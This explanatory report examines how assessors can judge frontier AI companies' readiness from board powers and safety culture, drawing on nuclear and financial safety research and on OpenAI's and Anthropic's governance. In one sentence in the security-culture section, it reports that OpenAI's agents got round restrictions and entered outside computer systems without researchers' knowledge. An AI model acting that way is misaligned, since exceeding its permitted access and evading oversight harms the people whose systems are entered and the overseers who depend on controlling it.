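# Assessing Boards and Safety Culture at Frontier AI Companies as Evidence of Readiness

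## What is being assessed, and who assesses it

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Outsiders often have to judge how well such a company is prepared for systems more powerful than its current ones. An investor wants to know how exposed they are to an accident, a business is about to build its product on the company's model, and a regulator has to decide where to look first. Few of them can see the work itself, so they tend to look at who sits on the company's board, what the company rewards, and how its staff seem to treat safety when a deadline is close.

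Companies keep much of the work secret, partly for good reasons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent audits of these companies, points out that publishing some details of how a model could help an attacker would itself help attackers. Developers may also run certain dangerous systems only internally, so tests of the public product would miss them. The same proposal contains the best argument for looking at governance, which is that it helps auditors judge how much to trust other information. For example, before deciding how far to believe an internal safety report, an auditor needs to know who wrote it and what incentives the writer faced.

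A worse reason for assessing boards is that they are easy to assess. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors drift, often unintentionally, towards what is easiest to observe and away from what matters most for risk. Anyone can compile a list of directors in an afternoon, but it is harder to find out who inside the company can copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model).

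### Readiness

Readiness means having the people, authority, procedures and safeguards to handle a stated level of AI capability before the company's models reach that level. A company may be ready for models that help an amateur write malicious code but not for models that break into well-defended networks on their own, so a claim of readiness can't be checked unless it specifies the level of capability.

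Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. The SaferAI framework study, named here after the organisation behind it, uses two thresholds that give readiness a more exact meaning. The risk threshold is a measurable sign, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, beyond which a model needs stronger protection. The control threshold is a measurable standard that the safeguards must meet once a model passes the risk threshold. A company should commit in advance to pausing development or deployment whenever it cannot meet the control threshold.

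A company can go from ready to unready when its models improve, even if nothing else about it changes. Suppose that in January a firm's safeguards meet the standard for the models it has. By June it has a new model that has passed the next risk threshold, where the required standard is higher. The firm has the same directors, security staff and policies, and its safeguards still meet January's standard, but it is unready because they don't meet the new one.

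This can happen quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies' safety practices by a panel of outside experts, opens with the case of Mythos, an Anthropic system that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them, in some cases for under $50 a run. Lead times matter too, because a company that needs nine months to secure its stored model weights is already late if its models will reach the dangerous level in six, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Safeguards can also become less effective when the model hasn't changed, since, as Stelling and colleagues note, attackers find new methods and people build better software around existing models.

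Companies seldom state the capability level in a form that anyone could test. Every company in the SaferAI framework study scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" with no measurement attached. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them in advance. The assessor will often have to supply the capability level, and should state it openly because the conclusion depends on it.

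### Boards, cultures and indicators

A board of directors has ultimate legal responsibility for overseeing a company, and it appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders normally elect the directors, but AI companies have departed from this practice. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees hold no equity in the company, elects some of them. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, without specifying how heavily. Boards do much of their work in committees, such as the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety and security across OpenAI. A board observer may attend meetings and receive the papers but has no vote.

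The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986, in a report on the meeting that reviewed that year's Chernobyl accident, and expanded on it in 1988. People quickly adopted the term but used it to mean different things. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals through which safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". On this view, safety culture covers structure as well as attitudes, and staff who follow good procedures mechanically do not yet have it.

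The group also foresaw that every organisation reading a description of a good safety culture would say it already did all this, a problem that anyone assessing an AI company will meet. Its answer was that attitudes, though intangible, have observable effects, which an assessor can use to test the attitudes themselves. Later writers have not agreed on what safety culture is. RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, finds no universal definition, and its *What is safety culture?* lists several, the first being "the way we do things around here". For AI companies, a workable definition is the shared norms and habits that decide how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. The conflict is essential to this definition because good and bad cultures look much alike when safety requires no sacrifice.

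Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say about safety priorities at one moment, usually in a survey. For example, a survey might measure climate by asking engineers whether they could stop a launch, and nine in ten might say yes. Whether an engineer has ever stopped one, and what happened to that engineer afterwards, is better evidence of culture.

Security culture applies the same norms and habits to protection against deliberate acts. The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* (2017) defines nuclear security culture as the characteristics, attitudes and behaviours that support, enhance and sustain nuclear security. Its *Enhancing Nuclear Security Culture in Organizations* (2021) covers threats from both insiders and outsiders. An AI company has to protect its systems, model weights and data. It also has to contain AI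 agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, a task with no close parallel at nuclear plants. The Argentine news outlet Cadena 3 reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, that OpenAI's agents had got round restrictions and into outside computer systems without the knowledge of the company's researchers.

Indicators can be leading or lagging. A leading indicator, such as a board's powers or a survey result, can be observed before harm occurs. A lagging indicator, such as an incident count, records what has already gone wrong. The IAEA group's 1991 list of measures for nuclear plants includes both kinds, though not under these names. Unplanned shutdowns and the severity of past events are lagging indicators, while a growing backlog of work orders is a leading one because it can give warning before anything breaks. The group thought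 a plant's record would reflect its culture over the long term, but assessors of AI companies may not have that long. Stelling and colleagues stress that some harms from advanced AI could be irreversible or global, which would remove the chance to learn gradually from accidents. This is why judgments of readiness rely so heavily on leading indicators, whether or not that reliance is justified.

### From the board to a decision

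Any effect a board has on safety is mostly indirect, because it does not train models or run safety tests. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, who shapes incentives. Those incentives shape norms, which in turn shape the decisions that lead to outcomes.

| Link | What an outsider can often see | What usually stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Board to chief executive | Directors' names, appointments and dismissals, published charters | What management tells the directors, and whether they press it |
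| Chief executive to incentives | Public targets, release dates, some terms of pay | Criteria for promotion and bonuses, shares of computing power |
| Incentives to norms | Accounts by current and former staff | What people do when a test result threatens a launch |
| Norms to decisions | Releases, delays, changes to the safety framework | Options that managers rejected, warnings that they overrode |
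| Decisions to outcomes | Incidents that the company or its victims disclose | Near misses and undetected failures |

Outsiders can see board changes and company decisions much more easily than they can see how one affects the other. They can learn, for example, that a new director has arrived and that the company delayed a model some months later. Whether the director's arrival contributed to the delay depends on incentives and norms inside the company, and the public evidence about those is mostly testimony from people who have left or who have an interest to protect.

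The nuclear literature supports the chain in outline. The IAEA group wrote that safety culture flows down from senior management, that high-level policies shape how individuals behave, and that incentives at a plant should not depend on production alone. It also expected nuclear safety to be an important item at board meetings. But the group explained that it used the present tense to describe the circumstances it wished to promote, so the 1991 text is expert opinion about how a good organisation works. It does not establish whether signs of this kind have predicted accidents, which is an empirical question.

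An inference also gets weaker as the chain of links behind it gets longer. Suppose an assessor thinks each of the first four links has an 80% chance of carrying a change in the board's priorities to the next stage, and treats the links as independent. The probability that the change reaches a decision is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The figures are invented, and real links are hardly independent, but someone who finds each step plausible can easily be too confident in the whole chain.

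Some boards can influence decisions more directly. Cadena 3 reports that OpenAI's SSC has the final say on whether the company releases a new model, which would let directors control a decision without relying on the company's norms. But the committee still depends on what staff measure and what managers report to it, so a culture in which people soften bad news can keep even a board with strong powers from using them effectively.

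### Three positions from which to assess

Most assessors, usually including journalists, academics and small investors, have only public documents. The SaferAI framework study also falls in this group, since its scores are based on what the companies' frameworks commit them to. Assessors can use these documents to compare companies on the same questions and notice when a promise gets weaker, but not to tell whether a company keeps it. The Future of Life Institute also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered, but answering was voluntary. The institute found that leaders' reassuring public statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from what the companies did, which made stated commitments an unreliable proxy for practice.

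A second group of assessors has a legal right to information. Under the European Union's AI Act, as Stelling and colleagues explain, providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risk can show compliance by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risk from models in internal use. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what would count as a violation remains unclear. These rights help most with obtaining documents, and a regulator who has the full text of a policy may still not know what staff do in the hours before a release.

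The third position is inside the company, where an auditor or an employee can watch people work and ask them questions. The IAEA wrote its guidance on security culture for organisations examining themselves, but notes that outside assessors can use the same methods, which are surveys, interviews, document review and observation. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the first, which lasts a few weeks or months, auditors interview key staff about reporting lines and take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they also review decision records and hold interviews across departments to find out how people make decisions in practice. An assessment of safety culture across the whole company first appears at the third level, a multiyear engagement. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this level might become possible in early 2027, given heavy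 investment.

Assessors lose independence as they get closer to the company. Companies usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An employee sees more of one team than any auditor does, but perhaps very little of the others, and has a salary at stake. Readers of an assessment should therefore find out early where the assessor stood in relation to the company and who set the terms.

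### A test case: a safety researcher joins the board

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its SSC. Assessing boards and culture means answering questions such as how much such an appointment should raise confidence in a company's readiness.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but he joined because he believed the company could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

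An appointment can bear on readiness in two ways, which are easily confused. First, it may be evidence of what the company is already like. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often ready companies make such appointments than unready ones do. If an assessor is initially 30% confident that a company is ready for a stated level, and ready companies are twice as likely as unready ones to make the appointment, the assessor's confidence should rise to about 46%. If both are equally likely to make it, confidence should stay at 30%. Confidence could even fall if companies mostly recruit well-known critics when they are in trouble, and Cadena 3 reports that this appointment came amid growing scrutiny of OpenAI's safety procedures.

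The appointment may also change the company through the board's influence on its decisions. That effect depends on what the new director can veto, what information reaches the committee, and whether there is enough time to influence decisions before models reach the next capability level. Almost none of that effect can have occurred by the day of the announcement.

### The steps of an assessment

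1. Name the company, the capability level and the date to which the judgement applies, and say from which of the three positions the assessor works.
2. Choose indicators, preferring those with some record of predicting safety in other industries, and write down what would count as good or bad before looking.
3. Establish what the board can do: whom it can dismiss, what it can stop, and who can replace its members.
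4. Record appointments and departures, and ask of each how likely an unready company would have been to make the same move.
5. Examine incentives, and look for decisions in which the company gave up money or time for safety.
6. Find out whether staff can raise concerns, and what has happened to those who did.
7. Judge security culture from outside reviews and from the company's handling of incidents.
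8. With access to the company, use interviews, records and observation to check the links that outsiders cannot see.
9. Combine the evidence into a judgement about the stated level, and list the events that would cancel it, such as a much more capable model, a serious incident or a new chief executive.

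## Choosing indicators that have predicted safety in other industries

Frontier AI companies have too short a history for anyone to check which features of their boards or cultures predict safe conduct. Researchers have studied hospitals, factories, banks and nuclear plants for much longer, and an assessor can borrow indicators from that work. An indicator is worth borrowing only if it has some record of predicting later outcomes, and even the best indicators have modest records.

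Most of the studies report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. In this field they are usually negative, because a better culture should go with fewer accidents. Suppose the correlation between survey scores and accident rates is −0.39, which is about as strong as these results get, and both measures follow a bell curve. Then about 63% of the sites with above-average scores will have below-average accident rates, compared with 37% of the sites with below-average scores. At −0.24, the figures are 58% and 42%. Differences of this size help an inspector choose which ten of a hundred sites to visit, but they are much weaker evidence about any one site.

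### Surveys of staff

Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, pooled studies of workers in jobs from offshore drilling to hairdressing. When they averaged staff's views of safety over a work group or a whole site, the correlation with accidents and injuries was −0.39, across 13 samples and 421 groups. (This and the other pooled figures below are corrected upward for unreliable measurement.) When they compared individuals, the correlation weakened to −0.14, across 27 samples and more than 27,000 people. One person's answers reflect their temperament and luck as well as the workplace, and most people have no accident to report in any given year. An assessor should ask for results averaged by team and should not read much into what a single employee thinks of the company.

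Safety knowledge was a surprisingly poor predictor of accidents. It correlated strongly with safe behaviour (0.61), but its correlation with accidents was only −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero in the three samples available. The number of staff who have completed a safety course is therefore probably weak evidence of safety.

Few studies have followed whole organisations over time. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) did so for 63 US nuclear power sites, 97% of those operating. In the summer of 2010, staff rated statements about safety at their plant on a seven-point scale, and an average of 46 people per site gave usable answers. The researchers gave each site an average score, then compared the scores with eleven measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011, including unplanned reactor shutdowns, safety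 complaints to the regulator and chemical impurities in the plant's systems.

Sites with better scores did better on seven of the eleven measures in the following year, with correlations between −0.26 and −0.45. The correlation with unplanned shutdowns was −0.27, but with only 63 sites, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.49 to −0.02, so the true relation could be substantial or close to zero. The score had no significant correlation in either year with the rate of industrial accidents, which is probably the first measure an outsider would ask for. Morrow and colleagues point out that such accidents are rare and that counting them leaves out near misses and minor events.

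Some survey questions tracked safety performance more closely than others. One group, labeled "questioning attitude", included a question on whether people promptly report conditions that could affect nuclear safety. Sites that scored badly on this group tended to have more complaints to the regulator in both years, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.48. The weakest group consisted of statements about the respondent, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Nearly everyone agreed with these (the average was 6.54 out of 7), so the answers barely differed between good plants and bad ones. For an AI company, this suggests asking staff what their colleagues and managers do, rather than how much the respondents themselves care about safety.

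### Advertised values and perceived integrity

A company's website is the easiest place to look for its values, but one of the least useful. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, read the websites of the large US companies in the S&P 500. Of these companies, 85% had a section on their culture, and 70% claimed integrity or something close to it. Companies that advertised integrity had more satisfied customers, but they were no more profitable than the rest and faced class-action lawsuits just as often. An early draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), reported that advertised values did not correlate with those held by employees or even managers. The economists' explanation is that claiming integrity on a website is so easy that most companies do it.

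Employees' opinions of management were more informative than the values companies proclaimed. Guiso and colleagues used surveys from 679 businesses that had applied for a place on a list of the best American employers between 2007 and 2011. They measured integrity by how strongly employees agreed that management's actions match its words and that management is honest and ethical. Among publicly traded companies, a one standard deviation higher score for perceived integrity was associated with 0.19 standard deviations higher Tobin's q and 0.09 standard deviations higher profitability. Tobin's q compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. The journal version, *The value of corporate culture* (2015), keeps both conclusions, that proclaimed values appear irrelevant and that perceived integrity is associated with stronger performance.

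These outcomes are financial, and a company could be profitable and honest with its staff but still careless with dangerous technology. The result is still relevant because an assessor of AI companies has to decide how far to trust published safety commitments. Staff see whether managers keep their word on many small matters that never become public, and the study suggests that their answers contain information that published commitments lack.

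### Boards and risk officers

The evidence on boards is thinner. Guiso and colleagues checked whether common measures of governance, such as the share of company insiders among the directors, correlated with employees' views of their company's integrity. The only clear correlation was that companies with a shareholder who owned at least 5% had lower perceived integrity. Publicly traded companies also scored about 0.21 standard deviations below similar private ones. The economists suspect that pressure to raise the share price makes integrity harder to sustain.

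Banking comes closest to a test of such indicators against a disaster, because the crisis of 2007–2008 hit all banks at about the same time. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how much standing risk management had at large US banks, using facts such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less exposure to rare, very large losses. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it.

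The second result is a reason for caution about giving an AI company credit simply for having directors who understand AI. Directors who know a business well may catch problems that others would miss, but they may also share its confidence that the risks are under control. The risk officer's standing looks like a better sign, although one crisis in one industry can't show that it caused the smaller losses. Perhaps cautious banks both paid their risk officers well and avoided bad loans.

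Commercial governance ratings combine many features of a board into one grade. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010) tested several that firms were selling to investors and found that they had little or no ability to predict later trouble, such as lawsuits and accounting restatements. Anyone designing a scorecard for AI companies' boards should expect it to do no better until there is evidence that it does.

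### When the accident comes before the bad score

A site may score badly on a safety climate survey because something has already gone wrong there. This reverse causation affects much of the research, because many studies counted injuries from the months before the survey and then described climate as the predictor.

In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne and colleagues separated studies that measured injuries first from studies that surveyed safety climate first. Injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with a group's later safety climate (10 samples), and climate had a correlation of −0.24 with the group's later injuries (11 samples). They call the difference very small and conclude that climate and injuries probably influence each other. The −0.24 figure is the relevant one for an assessor because only it measures how well safety climate predicts injuries.

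Even when the survey comes first, an existing problem at the plant can affect both the score and later performance. Suppose worn-out pumps cause shutdowns this year, which lower morale and the survey score, and the same pumps cause more shutdowns next year. The score would seem to predict the later shutdowns even if culture had nothing to do with them. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking whether the survey improves a forecast based on the plant's earlier record. Morrow and colleagues reported correlations with 2011 performance without adjusting for 2010 performance, and they say their results do not establish cause.

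Surveys also go out of date. In the studies that Beus and colleagues pooled, researchers counted injuries for an average of about nine months after the survey, and the longer they counted, the weaker the relation between survey results and injuries became. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study of hospital staff by Neal and Griffin, which found that a group's safety climate did not predict its accidents in the following year, although its safety behaviour did.

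The pooled figure also hides a lot of variation. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18 depending on the workplace, so in some places a better climate may go with no fewer injuries. *How it safety climate formed* (He, 2019) cites this meta-analysis and others in calling safety climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes, which seems fair as a statement about the average. The component that predicted injuries most consistently across workplaces was staff's perception that management is committed to safety, which had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries. Staff's opinion of safety procedures had a slightly positive correlation, but this came from only four samples and may well be noise.

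### When one person supplies both measurements

If the same people report both the safety culture and the accidents, their mood can create a correlation between the two. A worker who is angry with the company may rate its safety as poor and also remember more injuries. This common-method bias was a risk in the studies that Christian and colleagues pooled, because 92% of the individual-level safety measures were self-reported.

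They tested for this bias by comparing self-reported injuries with those in medical and official records. If mood were producing the correlation, it should be weaker when the injuries come from records. It was stronger, going from −0.13 to −0.20 for individuals and from −0.21 to −0.42 for groups, although only two of the group samples used self-reports. So the bias probably does not explain the main finding.

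Guiso and colleagues had to account for the halo effect. Well-paid staff may answer every question favorably, including questions about integrity, and a company that pays well may be performing well for other reasons. The researchers therefore adjusted for answers to a question that should be subject to the same bias but has little to do with integrity, such as whether the workplace is physically safe. Higher ratings for integrity were still associated with better performance. An assessor with access to the full results of an AI company's staff survey could make the same adjustment using answers about the office or benefits.

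In the nuclear study, reactor shutdowns and water chemistry do not depend on anyone's opinion of the plant, but complaints to the regulator can come from the same workforce that filled in the survey. Some of the other outcomes were inspectors' findings, sorted into categories the regulator had designed with safety culture in mind.

A survey can also mislead by measuring something other than culture. Beus and colleagues found that many questionnaires asked workers how dangerous their job was, which depends on the job as much as on the employer, and that such questions inflated the surveys' correlation with past injuries. The equivalent mistake at an AI company would be to ask staff how worried they are about advanced AI. Staff might be worried because the company is careless, or because it hires people who take the risk seriously.

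### The cases that are missing

Survivorship bias arises when a sample leaves out those who failed or left. The companies in the employer surveys had operated in the US for more than seven years and had chosen to apply for an award, so the data leave out young companies that collapsed and, presumably, most companies whose staff were miserable. We can't tell whether integrity would have mattered more or less at those companies. Surveys of a single company's staff have the same weakness. If the people most concerned about safety resign between two surveys, the average score may rise, and the company will appear to have improved.

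Accident investigations cover only failures. Investigators often find a weak safety culture behind a disaster, as they did after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. But they don't study the refineries that didn't explode, so we can't tell from their reports how many of those had an equally weak culture. The reports are good evidence of how a weak culture leads to an accident, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often it does.

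### Does any of this transfer to AI companies?

Morrow and colleagues write that nobody knows whether their results hold in other industries, and AI companies are further from nuclear plants than most.

One difficulty is that there are too few frontier AI companies for a study comparing them to settle whether an indicator predicts incidents. The Future of Life Institute grades nine, and the SaferAI framework study covers twelve. Suppose researchers surveyed ten companies and found a correlation of −0.39 between survey scores and later incidents, as strong as the best pooled result from other industries. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.82 to 0.32, which includes a strong relation, no relation and a moderate one in the opposite direction. The researchers would need around fifty companies for a good chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and there are not that many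 at the frontier.

Outcomes are hard to compare as well. The nuclear regulator counts unplanned shutdowns at every plant by the same rule, per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, while AI companies largely decide for themselves what counts as an incident and which incidents to disclose. Underreporting is a problem even for physical injuries. Beus and colleagues cite an audit suggesting that as many as two thirds of workplace injuries in the US went unreported. An AI company with good monitoring and honest managers may report more incidents than a careless rival, and a researcher who took the counts at face value would wrongly conclude that a good safety culture causes incidents.

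AI companies also change faster than nuclear plants. A reactor changes little from one year to the next, so a 2010 survey could reasonably help predict a plant's safety in 2011. In a year, an AI company may release several generations of models, and its staff may double. If surveys of stable workplaces become less predictive over the months, surveys of AI companies probably do so faster.

The most serious doubt is that almost all of this research is about predicting frequent, small events rather than catastrophes. In the studies Beus and colleagues examined that counted only more severe injuries, the correlation with climate was −0.08 before correction, compared with −0.24 in studies that included minor ones. The weaker correlation comes from only two studies with 50 groups, so it proves little, but it gives no reason to expect that an indicator that predicts minor injuries will also predict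 catastrophes. Workers also have a personal reason to notice when a site is unsafe, since they are the ones who get hurt, whereas the people most at risk from a misused AI model mostly work outside the company. And staff at a nuclear plant broadly know what a safe reactor looks like, while staff at an AI company may sincerely believe that a model is under control and be wrong.

### The case for using them anyway

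These doubts would be decisive if assessors could wait for better evidence, but they usually can't. A regulator who has to decide this month which company to inspect will rely on some view of the companies' cultures, and a well-designed staff survey is a better basis for that view than the chief executive's interviews. The likely mechanism also applies outside nuclear plants. In any organisation, people close to the work tend to notice problems first, and whether they speak up depends partly on what they expect to happen to them if they do.

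The record limits how far an indicator should move anyone's opinion. Suppose an assessor is 30% confident that a company is ready for a stated level of capability. If readiness correlated with survey scores as strongly as low accident rates do in the best pooled result, an above-average score would raise that confidence to about 42%. The increase should be smaller given the doubts about whether findings from other industries apply to AI companies. A good score therefore does little to offset direct evidence of weak safeguards, such as a test in which outsiders got past them.

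An assessor also cannot count each good score as new evidence, because ten survey questions with the same favorable answer may provide little more information than one. At the nuclear plants, staff ratings of management commitment and of decision-making had a correlation of 0.93, so a site that did well on one nearly always did well on the other.

AI companies could improve the evidence themselves. Ten companies are too few for a statistical study, but a large company has many teams, and much of the research that Christian and colleagues pooled compared work groups. A company or its auditor could survey fifty teams, then count how often each one skipped a required test or left a security fault unrepaired over the next six months. The results would show whether the survey predicts these lapses at an AI company, but not whether the chief executive's priorities matter, because all the teams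 share the same chief executive. The company should not tie managers' bonuses to the scores during the study, because that would give managers a reason to coach their staff on the answers.

In the table, "moderate" means that several studies link the indicator to safety outcomes, including outcomes that occurred after the indicator was measured. "Limited" means that the evidence comes from a single study or industry, or covers only financial outcomes. None of the ratings is based on data from AI companies.

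| Indicator | Evidence from other industries | Strength of record |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's view of management's commitment to safety | Fewer later injuries, in the studies pooled by Beus and colleagues | Moderate |
| Safety climate, averaged by team or site | Fewer accidents in two meta-analyses; better later performance at nuclear plants | Moderate, but varies widely between workplaces |
| Whether colleagues question and report hazards | Fewer complaints to the regulator a year later, in Morrow and colleagues | Limited |
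| Whether staff think managers' actions match their words | Higher market value and profit, in Guiso and colleagues | Limited |
| Standing of the chief risk officer | Fewer bad loans in the financial crisis, in Ellul and Yerramilli | Limited |
| Directors' expertise in the company's business | More risk before the crisis and worse results in it, in Minton and colleagues | Limited, and may point the wrong way |
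| Commercial governance ratings | Little or no prediction of later trouble, in Daines and colleagues | Weak |
| Staff's sense of their own responsibility for safety | Little relation to most measures of plant performance | Weak |
| Values advertised on the company's website | No detectable relation to profit or lawsuits | None found, apart from customer satisfaction |

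## Establishing what the board can do

Directors' expertise and commercial board ratings have been poor predictors, so an assessor should find out what a company's board has the power to do before looking at who sits on it. Five questions cover most of this.

1. Who elects each director, and who can remove them?
2. Who can stop the release of a model, and how many steps would it take?
3. What information reaches the board without anyone asking for it?
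4. Who can overrule the board, by a vote or by other means?
5. Who can change the answers to the first four questions?

Most of the answers are in the company's charter and, if it has sold shares to the public, its prospectus. Commitments to regulators sometimes add more. The third question is the hardest to answer from outside, because companies rarely publish what managers send to directors.

Each answer also needs a date. Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026 and gave its founders a new controlling share when it went public two months later, so a description of its governance written that summer is now wrong.

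### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that builds and sells the models. Each has its own board. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26% of the company's equity and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation has control regardless of the size of its stake because it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

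OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, so that they would not oppose its restructuring. On questions of safety and security, the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC) must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI must also give notice before it significantly changes its governance.

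The power to halt a release is unusually clear for this industry. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

The SSC's chair sits on the Foundation's board but attends the PBC's board meetings only as an observer, without a vote. The chair hears what the PBC's directors hear without having to ask for it. The lack of a vote matters less because the chair can take a concern back to the SSC, which can stop the release itself.

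But attending meetings doesn't protect directors from managers who soften bad news. Internal auditors, who check whether staff follow the company's rules, could give directors a second source of information. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

Critics object that the two boards have largely the same members. When the restructuring took effect, the SSC's chair was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. Someone who has approved a launch as a PBC director is unlikely to condemn it a week later as a Foundation director, or to vote for their own removal.

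OpenAI can cite two commitments in reply. On safety matters, the PBC's directors must put the mission first, so someone on both boards should not face conflicting duties. By late October 2026, the Foundation also had to have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not sit on the PBC's board.

This addresses the worry about divided loyalties better than the worry about people reviewing their own decisions. Two directors can't outvote the rest of the Foundation's board, so the board's independence on safety depends mostly on the SSC. An assessor should check how many SSC members also sit on the PBC's board.

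Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027. OpenAI's prospectus should show whether the listing will change the Foundation's right to appoint directors or the SSC's power over releases.

### The dismissal of November 2023

A board may have a power on paper that it can't use in practice, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023. At the time, the nonprofit's directors controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and investors had no vote in choosing the directors. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

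Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), and the board had to reverse its decision. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

According to Fortune, the dismissal was reportedly due in part to safety concerns. However, a law firm hired to review the events concluded in 2024 that a breakdown of trust caused it, not a concern about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. The episode is therefore little evidence of how OpenAI would handle a dispute over a dangerous model, but good evidence of who could overrule the board.

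Neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote. They prevailed because the company was worth little without its employees, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Many employees also had money at stake because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares.

The directors were also poorly informed. Helen Toner, who had voted for the dismissal, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter. Even a board with strong powers can't stop a launch if it finds out when the public does.

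An assessor can ask whose cooperation a board would need to use its strongest power, and what those people could do instead. A board that dismisses a popular chief executive needs almost the whole company to keep working. Delaying one model by a month requires much less cooperation, because few people would resign over it. The SSC's power to halt a release may therefore be more useful in practice than the Foundation's power to replace the PBC's entire board, although the Foundation's power looks far greater on paper.

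Even the narrower power could be hard to use. If a rival were about to launch a similar model, the committee's members would know how much a delay would cost. They would also remember that most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their own board seats.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic completed its initial public offering (IPO) on 20 November 2026. The offering comprised 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers got very little control over the company. The table summarises the five classes of stock in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before the sale.

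| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
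| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without weakening the founders' control, because the Class F share carries about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 that other shareholders can cast on a general matter. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that the founders could give away 98% of their own shares and still keep their say over the Class F vote.

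The seven founders jointly control the Class F share. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus, each has one vote on how to use it, and a majority normally decides. Four founders can therefore settle most questions that go to shareholders. The share's votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders, including the public, only if the founders can't reach a majority.

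The founders' share was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares Anthropic's seven drafts of the S-1 and finds no founders' share in the first, which left control with the trust. An assessment based on that draft would have missed half of the present arrangement.

The trust's power has also changed since its launch in 2023, when it could elect only a minority of directors and Anthropic planned for its share to rise in stages to a majority. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Lichtenberg reports that four of the five trustee seats were filled by late October 2026.

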